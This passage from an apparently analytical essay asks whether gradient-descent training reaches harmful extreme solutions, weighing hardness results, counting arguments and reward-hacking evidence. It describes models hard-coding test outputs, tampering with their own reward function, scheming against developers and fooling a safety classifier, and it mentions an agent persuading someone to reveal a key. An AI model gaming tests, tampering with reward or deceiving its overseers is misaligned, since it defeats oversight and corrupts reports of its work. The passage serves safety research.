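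With only two traits, however, this barrier is weak. If both start at 0.01 and each grows at a rate equal to its slope, they reach 1 after 4.6 units of time. If the gain were the product of ten traits, they would take about 10¹⁵ units. The argument is stronger if each trait also carries a penalty. Subtracting a constant penalty of 0.02 from each slope would make both traits shrink from 0.01 instead of growing. Long-term goals may well carry such a penalty, because they compete with performance on the current task. But a model could also do ordinary work better by understanding its situation and planning ahead, and training would then favour these traits.

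Another version assumes that abilities improve gradually. A model would manipulate people badly at first, and if training penalised these clumsy attempts, gradient descent would move away from manipulation before the model became good at it. However, honest tasks can also teach persuasion and planning. A model that can estimate its chances of success might not attempt manipulation until it is likely to work, leaving no clumsy attempts to penalise.

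### Counting bad solutions

Some risk arguments rely on how many bad solutions there are, without describing how training reaches one. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In the AI version, the space consists of possible goals, and only a tiny part of it is compatible with human survival.

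In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. In their example, four-digit addition, there are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each. A set of 992 training examples leaves about 10^430,096,561 ways to answer the remaining questions, and almost all of them get nearly every question wrong. Yet networks trained on those examples learn to answer new questions. Turner makes a similar case against counting arguments in a memo inspired by a draft of their essay.

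Large networks can also represent bad solutions. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for errors on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted nearly all the training examples but got less than 53% of new ones right, against 50% for guessing. Some of them were close to the network that ordinary SGD found, which got 98.5% right. Training could therefore find the bad networks, but it did so only when the loss favoured them.

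Parity is a less reassuring case. The transformer that Singhal and colleagues trained on a 10-bit parity memorised almost all of its 100,000 examples without learning the rule. Counting functions correctly predicts this failure but gets addition wrong. Counting weight settings wrongly predicts that the transformer would learn parity, at least if transformers resemble fully connected networks. By the earlier calculation for those networks, nearly all the settings that fit so many examples come close to computing the parity. Neither count reliably predicts what a network will learn, because that also depends on which solutions training can reach.

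Belrose and Pope's argument is about scheming, in which an AI deceives its developers while planning to pursue its own goals. They add that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when subtle cues suggest that it isn't being tested. The difficulty of learning parity supports their general point about networks. But an output that depends on one clear cue is far less sensitive than a parity of many bits. If a network struggles to learn to switch its behaviour in response to a cue, the more likely reason is that the cue is hard to recognise.

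### Exploits that training can reach

The hardness theorems for large parities describe targets for which a partial solution gets almost no credit. Many exploits do get partial credit, like the early terms of a staircase function. In the smile example, making the faces smaller allows more of them, and in the first version of the cauldron example, every extra bucket raises the score. The score therefore rises gradually as outcomes approach the extreme solution. But gradient descent works through small changes to the network's weights, and a network that tells good jokes is not necessarily a few such changes away from one that builds molecular faces.

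A more realistic case is a model that has to write a program and is rewarded according to the share of ten tests the program passes. The model can write the expected outputs directly into the program instead of solving the problem, and each test it passes this way adds a tenth of the full reward.

Even if the reward requires passing all ten tests, training can reinforce the exploit as soon as the model happens to try it. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 uses the exploit, which always passes, while honest attempts pass 30% of the time. If each round of training copies only successful attempts, the ratio of exploits to honest attempts grows by a factor of 3.3 per round, and after eight rounds exploits make up more than half of all attempts. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, this would take 88 rounds. Exploits therefore spread fastest on tasks that the model can't yet do properly. But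 if only one attempt in a billion used the exploit and each round had a million attempts, the exploit would probably never appear in training, as Turner's objection implies.

*The "Backchaining to Local Search" Technique in AI Alignment* (Shimi, 2020) describes a general method for checking such cases, which Shimi learned from the researcher Evan Hubinger. One starts with the feared behaviour and asks how ordinary training could produce it. In Shimi's example, a system gets a reward whenever its camera sees a friend, Tom, smiling, so it could put a photograph of Tom's smiling face in front of the camera. This is simpler than most ways of making a person smile, and a small change to it would lower the score. Shimi concludes that local search should often find such solutions, and that published lists of examples confirm this.

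Training would stay at the exploit because a small change would lower the score, but this doesn't explain how training would get there. The correct weights for a parity are also a minimum of the loss, and gradient descent can still fail to reach them. The relative simplicity of the photograph is the better argument, but it doesn't show a path either. Shimi suggests that if nobody can find a path, people may have overlooked one, or the problem may arise only with a completely different kind of learning algorithm. Looking for a path also doesn't suit every problem.

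The nearest unblocked strategy problem depends less on global search than edge instantiation does. After a penalty is added, a global search could move to a completely different solution, but gradient descent starts from the current weights, so it is likely to find a solution close to the penalised one. For example, if developers penalise programs that return fixed answers, a program that looks up the same answers in a table is only a small change away. However, a penalty might also weaken something that several exploits share, which would make the nearby ones less likely too.

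### Good solutions can be isolated too

If gradient descent can miss a harmful optimum, it can also miss the intended one, because the theorems apply equally to both. The transformer that Bai and colleagues trained on multiplication got most of the digits right but almost none of the products. Training had found a wrong solution that still received much of the available score. Intermediate steps made the right solution learnable, and in principle they could also make a harmful skill learnable.

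A wrong solution can also get the full score. Turner notes that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects gets the same reward as one that seeks the goal. Turner uses this to argue that training need not produce agents that care about reward, but it also implies that the agents need not care about what the designers intended.

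Yudkowsky considers limited optimisation a possible remedy for edge instantiation, but it would have to produce a system that predictably finds only solutions people consider normal. Gradient descent instead misses solutions that don't give it a usable signal, and these aren't necessarily the ones people would find extreme.

### How often models tamper with their reward

In a later essay on TurnTrout, Turner separates two kinds of behaviour that researchers call "reward hacking". In specification gaming, a model gets a high score in an unintended way, for instance by writing the expected test outputs into a program. In reward optimisation, the model pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the code that calculates it. Turner reports that specification gaming was common in the leading models of 2025 and accounts for almost all the reward hacking observed so far.

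Tampering was much rarer in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic study in which researchers tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials (about 0.02%). Turner takes this as support for the 2022 essay, because the model almost always left the reward function alone even though the function was obviously open to manipulation.

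This model seldom tampered, but further training could make tampering common even from a rate of one in 4,000. If tampering always succeeded and everything else succeeded half the time, each round of training would double the ratio of tampering to other behaviour, and tampering would be as common as everything else after about 12 rounds. The study also tested only for tampering, and a model could choose its actions for the sake of reward without touching the reward function. Turner knows of no reliable way to test for this. Even a chain of thought that mentions reward is ambiguous, because "reward" may be shorthand for doing the task well.

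Turner has since given up the original essay's argument that an agent early in training hasn't yet learned about reward, so training can't reinforce thoughts about it until other goals are well established. Language models learn about reward from text before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. A counterexample would be a model that tries to influence its reward signal and, across varied tasks, chooses more reward over completing the task in more than 70% of cases where it can't have both. The model must not have been instructed or specially trained to maximise reward.

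Pretraining also limits what the hardness theorems imply for such models. Abbe and Boix-Adserà's results require starting weights that treat all inputs alike, and pretrained weights don't. Abbe and Sandon proved that with suitable starting weights, SGD can learn anything that is efficiently learnable. The variance bound, however, holds for every setting of the weights, so even a pretrained network gets almost no gradient signal about a large parity whose subset is chosen at random after pretraining. But a real exploit isn't picked at random from billions of equally likely ones, and much of the knowledge it requires, such as how software tests work, may already be in the weights.

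### Search by the trained system

Yudkowsky's examples are about an agent that chooses plans, whereas the hardness results are about the process that trains a network. Hubinger and colleagues connected the two in the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* by considering trained systems that themselves search for options that score highly on an objective represented inside the system.

A powerful search can succeed where training fails. In the maze with 30 turns, random exploration finds the reward once in a billion attempts, but an agent with a map can start at the reward and trace the route back in 30 steps. In the capped cauldron example, training by trial and error would need around 12,000 runs of each plan to reliably distinguish the one that succeeds 99.99% of the time from the one that succeeds 99.9% of the time, while an agent that can calculate the probabilities needs no runs.

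Current AI systems are trained by gradient descent, but they already find solutions that gradient descent on labels alone would miss. Without searching exhaustively, GPT-5 wrote a program for the 10-bit parity, and an Anthropic model found an attack on the signature scheme HAWK.

Turner restricted the 2022 argument mainly to methods that adjust behaviour directly from reward, without planning. A footnote suggests that the key factor is how much of an agent's computation is search at the time it acts. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen went further, arguing that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that plans with an accurate model of its reward would pursue a high reward it had never received. However, many planning agents also rely on a learned estimate of how promising a situation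 is, and this estimate can differ from the true reward.

Belrose and Pope accept that a system may search internally but doubt that this makes it a schemer. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model suggests N plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If N is very large, they expect the system to choose plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never performing the surgery. If one suggestion in a million is like this, a set of ten will contain one about once in 100,000 cases, and a set of ten million almost certainly will.

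They argue that such a system would not plot to hack its server or blackmail the hospital, because those plans would not score best on a classifier trained on past lawsuits. That is a reasonable objection to the idea that every internal objective leads to scheming. But an operating room in which nobody ever has an operation is an example of edge instantiation. It suggests that maximizing a learned score can lead to a useless outcome rather than a cunning plan, and how dangerous that outcome is depends on what the system controls.

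### Training as a search for programs

Some researchers describe training as a kind of program search. They hypothesize that deep learning works because gradient descent tends to find simple programs built from reusable parts, much as a search for the shortest program would, but with a practical amount of computation.

The evidence comes mostly from looking inside trained networks. In one experiment, a small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 from about 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorised the examples. After much more training, it represented the numbers as points on a circle and added them by combining angles, and its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. In a network that recognises photographs, researchers found detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies that feed into a detector for cars.

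Critics object partly to the terminology, because program synthesis is an established field whose methods include trying every program, which gradient descent doesn't do. They also find the central claim less surprising than supporters do, since many researchers already expect networks to build solutions out of parts. Critics think training probably finds fairly simple programs but not the simplest, with some of the untidy connections found in living organisms. Supporters of the hypothesis acknowledge that the clearest examples come from a few unusually readable networks. They also have no precise definition of a program in a space of continuous weights.

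Parity is a difficult case for the hypothesis because it has a short program that gradient descent does not find. A preference for simple programs therefore does not by itself explain what gradient descent learns. Supporters suggest that training builds programs incrementally, and that simpler programs may lie on the way to more complex ones. This would explain why networks learn staircase functions and fail on large parities, but it would also mean that training is a local search that depends on useful intermediate stages.

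A general method for planning could have useful intermediate stages. Looking one step ahead often helps, looking two steps ahead helps more, and the same method helps with many tasks. If planning does have such stages, gradient descent could build a system that searches far more widely than gradient descent does. The hardness theorems don't rule this out, since they concern targets without such stages, but the program hypothesis doesn't show that it happens either.

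### Which premises the hardness results affect

| Premise | Effect of the hardness results |
|---|---|
| The best-scoring solution is often an extreme one | None, since this depends on the goal and not on the search |
| Training finds the best-scoring weights wherever they lie | False for large parities and similar targets |
| Training finds exploits that earn partial credit | Little, since the theorems for large parities do not cover such cases |
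| Banning one exploit leads to a similar one | Little, since a similar exploit may be only a small step away |
| A trained system can search widely for plans | None from the limits on gradient descent, but cryptographic limits still apply |

The cryptographic results limit even a very capable agent, because no efficient method can find every maximum if standard cryptography is secure. If the highest score requires a secret 128-bit key, for example, trying every key at a trillion guesses per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. The premise that a powerful search always finds the best solution is therefore false if taken literally. This limit gives less protection in practice, because the agent might find the key in an unprotected file or persuade someone to reveal it.
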